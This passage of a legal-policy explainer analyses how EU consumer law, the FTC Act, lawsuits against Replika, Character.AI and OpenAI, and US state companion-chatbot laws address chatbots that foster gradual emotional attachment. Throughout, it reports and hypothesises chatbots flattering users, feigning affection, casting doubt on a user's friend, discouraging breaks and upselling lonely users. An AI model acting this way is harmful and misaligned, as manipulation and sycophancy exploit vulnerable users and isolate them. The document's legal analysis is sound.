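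An off switch for autoplay is easy to imagine because the videos remain available without it. In a companion app, the simulated relationship is most of what people pay for. Turning it off might leave only a polite assistant, or an app with no function. A company could offer a milder setting, such as one that stops the chatbot from sending messages first or saying it missed the user. But the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that a setting that only toned down a very effusive chatbot could backfire.

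People would also have to use the switch. The Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, but Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it rejected this partly out of concern for business models and consumer experience. She compares the result to cookie banners, which leave people to protect themselves through tiresome settings. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred that such features stay off until a consumer turns them on, though people who answer consultations are not a random sample. Her criticism seems especially apt for companion apps, because a user who has become attached to a chatbot is probably the least likely to turn off its displays of affection.

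She also worries that companies might use the switch as a legal defence. Some features covered by Article 17 may already be unlawful under Article 10 or the general clause, and she wants the text to make clear that offering a switch does not excuse manipulation. The German journalist Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, also complains that the proposal is too soft on addictive mechanisms.

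Industry critics object to the category of addictive design itself. Patrick Grady, head of European tech policy at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US-based think tank, said that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction (ITIF, 2026). He also said that a test based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply to books and television.

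The point about evidence is weaker than it sounds, because consumer law doesn't usually require a diagnosis before mandating a setting in an app. The point about definition is stronger, because nobody has said how much time with a chatbot would be excessive for an adult who lives alone. Researchers have shown that a relationship-seeking manner increases attachment, but attachment is different from compulsion, and none of the trials tested an off switch.

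Rules on addictive features could also take away something useful. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, calls for careful drafting to keep the benefits of potentially addictive features. An off switch does this better than a ban because people who find a companion comforting can leave it on. Before the proposal, Freshfields' *The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act* warned that lawmakers might ban features users value, and that new rules would overlap with the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. The Commission mostly chose switches over bans for addictive features for adults. The overlap remains, since an AI Act authority and a consumer regulator could now apply different tests for manipulation to the same chatbot.

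### The same two losses under the proposal

Under the proposal, the example user's renewal would still be easier to bring within the law than her other loss. The leaked draft would require companies to remind customers before a subscription renews automatically and to provide a clear cancellation button. Neither would have changed much, because she knew about the renewal and wanted it. If the company had offered no way to turn off the simulated relationship, a regulator could call that unfair without examining her state of mind. To get a refund, she would probably have to show that she would have turned it off and then not renewed. That would be difficult to show because she was enjoying the chats in week eight.

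If the company had offered the switch and she had left it on, she might be worse off than under the current Directive. The company could argue that she chose the relationship when she subscribed and again each time she ignored the switch. A regulator could invoke Article 29, which bans conduct that undermines the new digital rules, but only if the company had discouraged her from using the switch. A chatbot that pleaded with her not to turn off its feelings would be an obvious example.

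The law would still not cover her decision to leave the club in its own right. Article 3(3) would strengthen the indirect argument, because nobody could deny that her long evenings in the app involved transactional decisions. A regulator could then use Article 17 to require a switch, or Article 10 to stop the remarks about her friend if they formed a pattern. Either measure might help later users stay in their clubs, though it would not establish why she left hers.

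### Fines and the road to adoption

Under Article 35(6), the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It would act only on widespread infringements with an EU dimension, which the current cooperation rules define as those affecting consumers in at least two thirds of member states that together have at least two thirds of the EU's population. In cross-border cases, national authorities' maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. For a company with €100 million in worldwide turnover, of which €20 million came from those countries, the Commission could fine up to €6 million, while national law might cap the fine at €800,000.

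BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026) supports the proposal. According to 东方财富网, Germany's government does not support it and argued in October 2026, before publication, for amending the existing directives instead. It said the Commission had not sufficiently shown why the Directive should become a regulation. This objection concerns the structure of the whole law, and the Commission needs a regulation because it can enforce only rules that apply directly.

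Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and either could change the wording on AI interactions. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. The Digital Services Act entered into force almost two years after the Commission proposed it. If the Digital Fairness Act moves at the same pace, companies would not have to comply with it until late 2029.

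## US enforcement against Replika, Character.AI and OpenAI

EU consumer law was hard to apply to the example user leaving the club because that was not a decision about a product. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, one of the main US rules, has no such requirement. It bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and its unfairness test does not mention decisions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it. States have similar laws, which their attorneys general enforce and which consumers can often sue under.

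Since 2024, parents, advocacy groups and state attorneys general have used these laws, along with ordinary liability law, against the companies behind Replika, Character.AI and ChatGPT. Many describe users' gradual attachment to the chatbots in detail, but their cases mostly depend on a death, the involvement of a child or a false claim.

### Deception and unfairness

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices or conduct regarding a product. When a company aims its advertising at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

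Congress wrote the unfairness test into the Act in 1994. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, if they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

| | Deception | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| What the company did | Misled people by a claim, omission or practice | Any practice |
| Effect on a decision | Likely to affect a choice about the product | None required |
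| Injury | No separate proof required | Substantial, hard to avoid and not outweighed by benefits |
| The example user's renewal | Covered if something misleading was likely to influence it | Covered if paying the fee was an injury |
| Leaving her club | Covered only through her use of the app | Covered if losing that company was a substantial injury |

### Do emotional harm and lost time count as injury?

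In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC wrote that substantial injury usually involves money or a risk to health or safety, and that emotional harm is not ordinarily enough. Its example was an advertisement that offends some viewers, which is very different from dependence on a chatbot. In a footnote, the FTC said emotional harm might count in extreme cases with clear tangible injury, which it compared to debt collectors' harassing late-night phone calls. A user who was hospitalized could rely on the harm to her health, but sadness at being apart from a chatbot probably would not qualify.

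Courts have counted lost time as harm before. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's case against Neovi, whose software let fraudsters draw cheques on other people's bank accounts. The court took into account the time and trouble victims spent getting their money back. Those victims got nothing else for their time, whereas the example user enjoyed her conversations, so a court would need a reason to treat her time as lost.

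Small sums can add up to a substantial injury. In 1988 another appeals court upheld the FTC's decision against Orkin, a pest control company that had raised annual fees it had promised to keep fixed. Orkin collected over $7 million from about 200,000 customers, or roughly $35 each.

Suppose a companion app has a million subscribers who each pay $70 a year, and 1% of them renew only because the chatbot played on their fear of being alone. Those 10,000 renewals are worth $700,000, a sum the FTC could calculate without measuring anyone's loneliness. It would still have to show that the design caused the renewals, and that these customers were worse off for paying for something they may have enjoyed.

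### Can a user reasonably avoid an attachment?

Appeals courts have held that consumers can reasonably avoid an injury if they have reason to anticipate it and the means to avoid it. With a gradual attachment, users tend to have the means before they have the reason. In week one the example user could easily have deleted the app, but she had no particular reason to expect that she would drop her club. By week eight she might have noticed that she was going out less, but deleting the app would have meant giving up the only confidant she had told all her fears.

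A company would answer that she could have stopped any evening and that newspapers have reported on dependence for years. The FTC's 1980 statement partly counters this by listing undue influence over highly susceptible buyers among the practices the agency would act against. Its example was selling fake cures to seriously ill cancer patients, who are more obviously susceptible than a lonely but otherwise healthy adult.

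The Florida Attorney General's Office makes a simpler argument in its *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, under a state consumer law with almost the same unfairness test. It argues that users cannot avoid ChatGPT's harms because OpenAI does not make them aware of the dangers. OpenAI could weaken that argument by adding a prominent warning. A warning would do less to weaken the timing argument, because reading it in week one may not help a user much in week eight.

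The benefits a company can claim depend largely on how a regulator defines the practice. If it is defined as offering companionship, the company can point to users who feel better for it, and the trial results are mixed enough to make that a serious defence. But it is hard to think of a benefit if the practice is defined as bringing up a user's fears just before her renewal date.

A regulator must also connect the practice to the injury. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises the state's legislature, reported little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population. But it found documented harm to adults as well as minors, and recommended legislation. The FTC's task is somewhat easier because its standard covers practices "likely to cause" injury. The trial by Kirk and colleagues would help show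 that a chatbot's manner causes attachment, but not that it causes injury.

### The complaint against Replika

In January 2025 three advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate Luka, the company behind Replika. One of them, the Tech Justice Law Project, described the complaint in *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025). The groups first allege that Luka's advertising promised therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, misstated scientific research and included testimonials from customers who did not exist, with real people's social media handles added to make the testimonials look genuine.

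The second part concerns design. The groups argue that Luka made Replika seem as human as possible, that this deceives users into unhealthy attachments, and that the resulting dependence harms their mental health, finances and social lives. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, the groups also object to the upselling. Users had described upgrade prompts as intrusions that broke their immersion, which the groups treated as evidence of manipulative design.

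Allegations of false advertising are the easiest to prove, because an investigator can ask Replika's developer, Luka, for the names of the people in its testimonials and the research behind its promises. Since October 2024, the FTC has had a rule against fake testimonials that allows it to seek fines for knowing violations. But a company could remove every false advertisement without changing how its chatbot behaves eight weeks into a relationship with a user.

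Simulated affection is harder to treat as deception because most users know they are talking to software. The groups would have to show that people can know this and still be misled. Florida's attorney general makes this argument about ChatGPT, claiming that users who know it is a machine may still believe it is "an actual aware artificial intelligence". Some users surely believe that, and a survey could measure how many. The example user never thought her chatbot was conscious, though she came to feel that it understood her better than her friend did.

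The upselling claim is probably the most useful of the three for addressing relationship-based influence, because it ties a user's attachment to a payment with a date and a price. If an app offered an upgrade whenever a user said she felt alone, the FTC could compare the timing of the offers with the content of the chats. Without that comparison, each offer would look like ordinary marketing.

The FTC does not have to act on such a complaint, and private groups cannot sue under Section 5. Mills's review of legal action against companion apps, written 19 months later, mentions the complaint but no resulting FTC case. Consumer Federation of America's complaint *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), joined by 21 other groups, requested an investigation of chatbots that pose as therapists. It too relies on a claim that investigators can check,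 because a chatbot has no licence to practise.

### Italy's fine and the FTC's inquiry

Italy's data protection authority moved faster than the FTC and, according to Mills, fined Luka four months after the US complaint. The fine was for data-protection failings such as poor age checks, so the authority did not have to decide whether Replika manipulated anyone. Adults could become just as attached to Replika even if Luka verified their ages and used a properly worded consent form.

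In September 2025 the FTC began an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not Replika's maker, Luka, to hand over information. Its questions included how the companies make money from users' engagement and how they monitor their chatbots' negative effects, particularly on children, before and after release. A case about gradual influence would need internal evidence of that kind.

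The orders are part of a study and do not allege that any company broke the law, although the FTC can use what it learns in later cases. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its report until September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in the middle of 2029.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he killed himself in February 2024, after months of conversations on Character.AI, many with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* lists her claims as product liability, negligence, intentional infliction of emotional distress, unjust enrichment, wrongful death and breach of Florida's consumer protection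 law.

Much of Garcia's case concerned relational influence. In testimony to the US Senate, she criticised the chatbots' design, including a memory "that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025). Her consumer-law claim was narrower and concerned chatbots that presented themselves as real people or as therapists. The liability claims required a defect that caused an injury, and a death was clearly an injury. No judge had to decide at what point the attachment became unlawful.

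On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. Futurism reports that she dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so she did not decide whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. She treated Character.AI as a product for liability purposes, but only where the claims concerned defects in the app and not the ideas or expressions within it.

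That distinction is a problem for anyone who complains of gradual influence. A missing age check is clearly part of the app, and so is a memory that users cannot turn off. A chatbot's suggestion that a friend may not really listen is closer to expression. In the example user's case, design and expression worked together, because the memory mattered mainly through what the chatbot said with it. She would do better to challenge how the company trained its chatbot to agree with people than to challenge any particular sentence.

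Character Technologies settled the case in January 2026, along with four other wrongful-death suits, before a jury could consider causation. Other courts do not have to follow Conway's ruling. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, had predicted that the ruling would encourage more suits over online addiction. He also said early wins like this one might offer claimants "false hope".

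### The free-speech defence

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. Conway said she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbots' output as speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. She also allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The title of Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) slightly overstates her ruling, because she left open whether the output is speech.

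Free-speech advocates think the judge should have dismissed the case. The campaign group FIRE calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and points out that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. In 1988, for example, a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had shot himself while listening to Ozzy Osbourne. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also criticises the ruling.

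Past cases favor the companies, but unlike an Ozzy Osbourne record, which is the same for every listener, a chatbot adapts to one person and can use what that person has confided. This difference matters for relational influence. Courts might decide that it puts a chatbot's output outside the First Amendment, or only that it gives states a better reason to regulate.

If chatbot output counts as speech, a rule against chatbots telling users "I missed you" would restrict speech based on its content, which US courts rarely allow. False advertising isn't protected in this way, so an attorney general who wants to avoid the free speech dispute has good reason to focus on what the company told the public about its chatbot.

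Judges may soon have to revisit whether a chatbot is a product and whether the First Amendment shields its developer. In three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A victim's widow has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

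### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026 under its consumer protection and data protection laws. The state's attorney general, Russell Coleman, alleges that the chatbot "preys upon children's inability to distinguish between real and artificial 'friends'", as quoted in WKMS's *Kentucky AG's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026). He wants the court to bar the company from further deceptive or unfair practices.

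Kentucky also alleges that the company designed its chatbots to make users emotionally attached. That allegation could apply to adults too, but Coleman's argument about children could not, because the example user always knew which of her friends was artificial. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that the law firm representing Kentucky helped lead the litigation over opioids and social media addiction, where harm also built up through repeated use.

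### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida's June 2026 complaint describes gradual influence in more detail. The attorney general's office argues that ChatGPT's memory lets it simulate a personal connection and draws users further into conversation. It also argues that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter people and avoid telling them no. The practices it calls unfair include features that promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use" and ChatGPT's false appearance of human emotion. Neither allegation is limited to children, and both concern a general-purpose assistant.

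The office's evidence on attachment is weaker than its allegations. It cites the trial by Fang and colleagues, in which heavy use was only correlated with dependence. It also cites Drexel University researchers who found all six components of behavioural addiction in teenagers' online posts about chatbots, but teenagers who post about their overuse are unlikely to be typical.

Its most relevant story about an adult is that of Allan Brooks, who spent weeks discussing mathematics with ChatGPT and came to believe he had made historic discoveries. ChatGPT told him he needed a paid subscription to develop his theory further, and he bought one immediately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chat logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of their communications and flattered him in 91%.

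Brooks's purchase resembles the example user's renewal, since both followed weeks of agreeable messages. But Brooks paid because he believed ChatGPT's assurances that his discoveries were real. The example user's chatbot made no comparable claim about what she was buying.

Much of the rest of the complaint concerns suicides, shootings, children and OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT is safe and reliable. The state seeks up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a court counted one violation for each of 1,000 users, the maximum would be $10 million. OpenAI would struggle to claim it did not know of the link between heavy use and dependence, because its employees helped write the research on it.

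No court has yet ruled on whether these allegations amount to a breach. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for an order barring OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*).

### Eight more states, and one adult user

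On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that they all accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT agreeable to build users' trust, then abusing that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violent attacks. Although the trust may build slowly, the alleged abuse consists of particular replies that lawyers can identify and date.

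Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The example user is not a teenager, but her chatbot did something close to this when it raised doubts about her friend. The Arizona attorney general's announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI*, presents the suit mainly as one about deception over ChatGPT's safety.

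OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It introduced a version for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune notes that the states' allegations may all date from before then. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous.

The states can build on a recent settlement with Meta. Fortune reports that in August 2026 the company agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures, ending a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media. States can evidently win design changes over harm that accumulates, at least when the users are children. But the settlement does not establish what the law requires or how a court would treat a case involving adults.

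One private suit comes closer to the example user's situation. The plaintiff, Chesterton, alleges that OpenAI engineered GPT-4o to maximise engagement through persistent memory, imitation of human empathy and replies that affirmed people's emotions. According to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*, she completed a partial hospitalisation programme, tried to return to work and then went on medical leave. Her claim does not depend on a death or on being a child, but she has medical records to support it, which the example user would not have.

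| Case | Alleged influence over time | What else the case relies on | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the FTC about Replika | Human-like design induces dependence | False health claims and fake testimonials | No resulting FTC case reported by August 2026 |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Months of conversations with a chatbot that remembers | The death of a 14-year-old | Settled in January 2026 |
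| Kentucky v. Character Technologies | Design elicits emotional attachment | Children who cannot tell real friends from artificial ones | Filed in January 2026; the company is now bankrupt |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Memory, flattery and feigned emotion prolong use | Deaths, minors and claims about safety | Back in state court since September 2026 |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | Agreeable replies build trust | Dangerous advice, minors and claims about safety | Filed in October 2026 |
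| Chesterton v. OpenAI | Memory and flattery maximise engagement | Hospital treatment and medical leave | Filed; no ruling reported |

### What the example user could recover

The example user could complain to the FTC but could not sue under Section 5. Even if the agency took her case, it might not get her money back. In AMG Capital Management (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could not use its usual route to court to obtain refunds. The agency can still seek them in other ways, such as when a company breaks a specific FTC rule. But a first case about attachment would more likely end in an order to change the product.

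State law gives her a better chance of recovering money. In Florida, consumers can sue for their actual damages, which courts usually measure as the difference between a product's value as promised and its value as delivered. If she paid $70 for an app advertised as therapeutic, and a court decided it was worth $40 without the therapeutic benefit, she would recover $30. If the company had promised only a friendly chatbot, she would probably recover nothing, because she received what was promised.

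She could not recover anything for the club this way, because Florida's consumer law excludes claims for personal injury. Product liability law normally requires physical injury or damaged property, and she has suffered neither. A claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress requires outrageous conduct, and a court is unlikely to find ten weeks of kind messages outrageous.

A state attorney general would not have to rely on a single user's losses. If the company's records showed that thousands of users withdrew from other people after similar remarks from the chatbot, the state could ask a court to order the company to retrain it. The unfairness test permits such a case in principle, but a judge would have to accept loss of contact with other people as a substantial injury, and none of these suits has yet raised that question on its own.

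### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Even a successful claim brings in little money if the company cannot pay. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, owing more than $50 million, and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits. States can generally continue suits that enforce their consumer laws and can obtain orders about the company's conduct, but they must collect any money through the bankruptcy.

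In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI said it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims to the fullest extent the law allows. That generally means a buyer does not inherit lawsuits over what the old company did. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs, an investment vehicle, won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence and some other assets.

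Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash. With Disney's money, the sale would bring in at most about $44.7 million in cash, less than the reported debts even before legal fees. Users with small refund claims would usually rank behind secured lenders and could expect only part of what the company owed them. The bankruptcy court still has to approve the deals, and Faisal says the hearing is set for 7 and 8 December.

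The new owner would have to obey consumer law from the day it took over, but an order against the old company might not bind it unless the terms of the sale required it. In a notice to the court on 14 October, state attorneys general said that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The notice only reserved their right to object. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of users' data in November.

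Deleting the chat records would protect people's privacy but could destroy their best evidence. A former user would need the full history to show how a chatbot had influenced her over several months, and so would a regulator looking for a pattern across users. A court that ordered deletion would therefore first have to give users a chance to obtain copies.

Shutting the platform down would protect future users but do some harm to those already attached. Mills writes that users reported grief when Replika restricted its romantic features in February 2023 under regulatory pressure. A court or regulator that wanted to end a harmful attachment might therefore have to let users withdraw gradually.

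## US state laws that list forbidden chatbot behaviour

A state that sues under the unfairness test has to show that a chatbot injured people or was likely to. Some newer state laws avoid this requirement by banning specific chatbot behaviour, such as claiming to have feelings. If a chatbot tells a 15-year-old that it missed her, the chat log is most of the evidence the state needs under such a law, and the state doesn't have to show that the message changed any decision she made.

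Because these laws list forbidden behaviour, a regulator can act in the first week of a user's relationship with a chatbot, before any harm has built up. But legislators have to decide in advance which behaviours to forbid, and so far most of their lists are meant to protect children.

### The twelve laws passed by September 2026

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by 1 September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

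All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. All except New York's and Rhode Island's add protections for minors, which generally require "reasonable measures" against sexual content, emotional manipulation and features that maximise engagement, such as points and rewards. Several also prohibit chatbots from posing as mental health professionals.

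Most of the laws cover only chatbots that seem human and can sustain a relationship over several conversations, but five cover anything that simulates human conversation. Connecticut's law differs from the rest. Tobey and colleagues explain that it bars companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if they could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. A company could therefore breach the law before its chatbot had sent any harmful messages.

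California and New York have since passed stricter laws for minors, and New York's has the longer reach.

### New York's twelve restricted features

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law covers any generative AI system with a written or spoken interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs" (New York State Senate, 2026, *S. 9051--B*). It applies even if a company does not market the system as a friend, so it covers general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. Customer service bots and research tools are exempt only if they cannot talk about anything else.

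The law restricts twelve features for users under 18. The table applies each one to the example user's messages as if she were 15.

| Restricted feature | The example user's messages, if she were 15 |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions | Covers "I missed you" |
| Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship, or a position of authority | Covers presenting itself as her friend |
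| Giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals, even when asked | Covers the doubts about her friend, if the chatbot presents them as its own view |
| Flattery or sycophancy | Probably covers some of its agreement with her complaints |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | Covers asking out of the blue how she is coping |
| Using health or personal information from over 12 hours ago or from an earlier session | Covers bringing up fears from weeks ago |
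| Deceiving minors about being a machine without feelings | Might also cover "I missed you" |
| Other features that simulate a relationship or deceive minors, if the attorney general names them in regulations | Depends on the regulations |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Does not apply |
| Encouraging secrecy, self-isolation or not seeking help | Might cover the doubts about her friend |
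| Optimising engagement in ways that override safety guardrails | Nothing suggests this |
| Sexually explicit material | Does not apply |

Almost everything in her ten weeks of conversations matches something on the list. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the chatbot that made adults more attached had several of the listed traits, which is some evidence that the list targets the right behaviour.

The evidence for restricting memory is weaker, because remembering earlier chats made surprisingly little difference in that trial. The restriction could also do harm. In *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, Brinsa (2026) relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The law might stop the chatbot from warning her based on what she said earlier. It might also stop a chatbot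 from taking account of what a child had said about self-harm the night before.

Other items are hard to apply because the law does not define them. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". In another of the forum's examples, reported by Brinsa, a child confides something and the chatbot replies that it is proud of her, which might be illegal flattery or ordinary encouragement. Whether the ban on opinions applies may depend on phrasing. If a child asks which of two opening sentences is better, "I prefer the second" looks like a personal opinion, while "the second is clearer" probably does not.

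The law applies if a feature produces restricted output "at any point" in an interaction, so one message may be enough to trigger it. A company could argue that the law restricts "design features" and that one stray sentence is not a feature. The attorney general can clarify such points in regulations.

### Age checks and penalties in New York

Under the New York State Senate text, a company may provide the restricted features only after it uses an approved method to determine that a user is not a minor. It cannot rely on a user's statement that she is an adult, but it may accept her statement that she is a minor. It must offer more than one method, including at least one that either does not rely on government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must generally delete the information after the check.

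Only the attorney general can sue under the law's enforcement section, and can do so before a breach occurs. A court can order refunds, damages, the surrender of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. It can also impose civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

The law does not specify whether each message or each affected child counts as a violation. Suppose a chatbot told each of 1,000 children 20 times that it missed them. The maximum penalty would be $25 million if a court counted children and $500 million if it counted messages.

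Investigators could probably prove many breaches by testing the chatbot themselves. To check the memory restriction, for example, a tester could mention a fear, wait 13 hours and see whether the chatbot brought it up.

### California and Washington

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, contains no comparable list. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Morgan Lewis (2026) points out that the law lacks the stronger bans on manipulative engagement that Washington and Oregon have passed.

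Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, adds a list of forbidden chatbot behaviour. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), also deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors. The deletion has no start date of its own, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacement duties start on 1 July 2027. California therefore appears to have left a six-month gap in which companies do not have to send children the break reminders that SB 243 required.

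| | New York, S9051B | California, Adam's Law | Washington, HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Chatbots covered | Nearly any that can hold an open-ended conversation | Companion chatbots | Chatbots that can sustain a relationship over several conversations |
| What breaks the law | Providing a listed feature | Failing to take reasonable measures against listed behaviour | Failing to take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques |
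| Users protected by the list | Everyone the company has not determined to be an adult | Children, or everyone if the company does not determine ages | Known minors, and users of chatbots directed at minors |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm | The attorney general and injured users |

Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) lists "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a chatbot "to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user". One of these is making statements "designed to discourage taking breaks or to suggest the minor needs to return frequently". Adam's Law, in California, has almost the same clause but leaves out "designed to", so a prosecutor would not have to show what the statement was meant to do. The California clause is therefore somewhat easier to apply to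 "before you go, I want to say one more thing", the most effective message in the goodbye experiments.

Washington's list fits the remarks about the example user's friend better than California's does, because it includes outputs "designed to promote isolation from family or friends". California has no such clause. Its closest item is a ban on encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. California also bans discouraging a child from sharing health or safety concerns with a professional or a suitable adult, but a friend the user's own age would not normally count as either.

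Adam's Law relies more on default settings, which only a parent can change. These settings turn off push notifications and memory between conversations, and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. The law's definition of memory excludes information needed to keep the child safe, so a chatbot could still remember a peanut allergy.

Companies must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot and, from 2029, undergo independent audits. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million, which probably include the makers of most companion apps, are exempt from the audits until 2032.

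### The example user at her own age, and at 15

The example user is an adult, so New York's restrictions protect her only until the company has checked her age. If she refuses the check, the company must either leave out the restricted features or turn her away. She could refuse as a way of asking for a less affectionate chatbot, but someone who enjoys the affection would probably agree to the check.

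After that, only New York's 2025 companion law would cover her, because it applies to users of all ages. It covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted emotional questions and sustain a conversation about personal matters, according to AGG's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?*. Companies must remind users that they are talking to AI at the start of each session and at least every three hours. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* reports a penalty of up to $15,000 a day. Even if her company sent every reminder, the ten weeks would probably go much as before, because she always knew the chatbot was software.

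California law would protect her even less. SB 243 requires a notice only if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. From July 2027 she might benefit indirectly, because Adam's Law lets a company skip determining users' ages if it gives everyone the children's protections.

Washington has a rule covering users of all ages that might reach relationship-based influence. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from producing anything that conflicts with the notice that it is artificial and not human. A user could argue that "I missed you" conflicts with that notice. A court might well disagree, since a chatbot can send that message without denying that it is a machine.

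If she were 15, New York's attorney general could prove a breach with one line of her chat log. Compensation for the club would be much harder to get, because the state can recover damages only for losses that a violation caused, directly or indirectly.

A child can sue in her own name in California, but only if she has suffered a financial loss of more than $1,000 or emotional harm that amounts to "serious emotional distress", according to the text on GovBuddy. A subscription fee and a lost club would probably meet neither condition. Washington lets injured users claim their actual damages, which a court can increase up to threefold within a $25,000 cap, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. But the state's consumer law compensates only injury to business or property, so she might recover the fee but nothing for the club.

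The lists therefore remove the need to prove harm when a state wants to stop a practice, but not when a user wants compensation.

### Behaviour nobody designed

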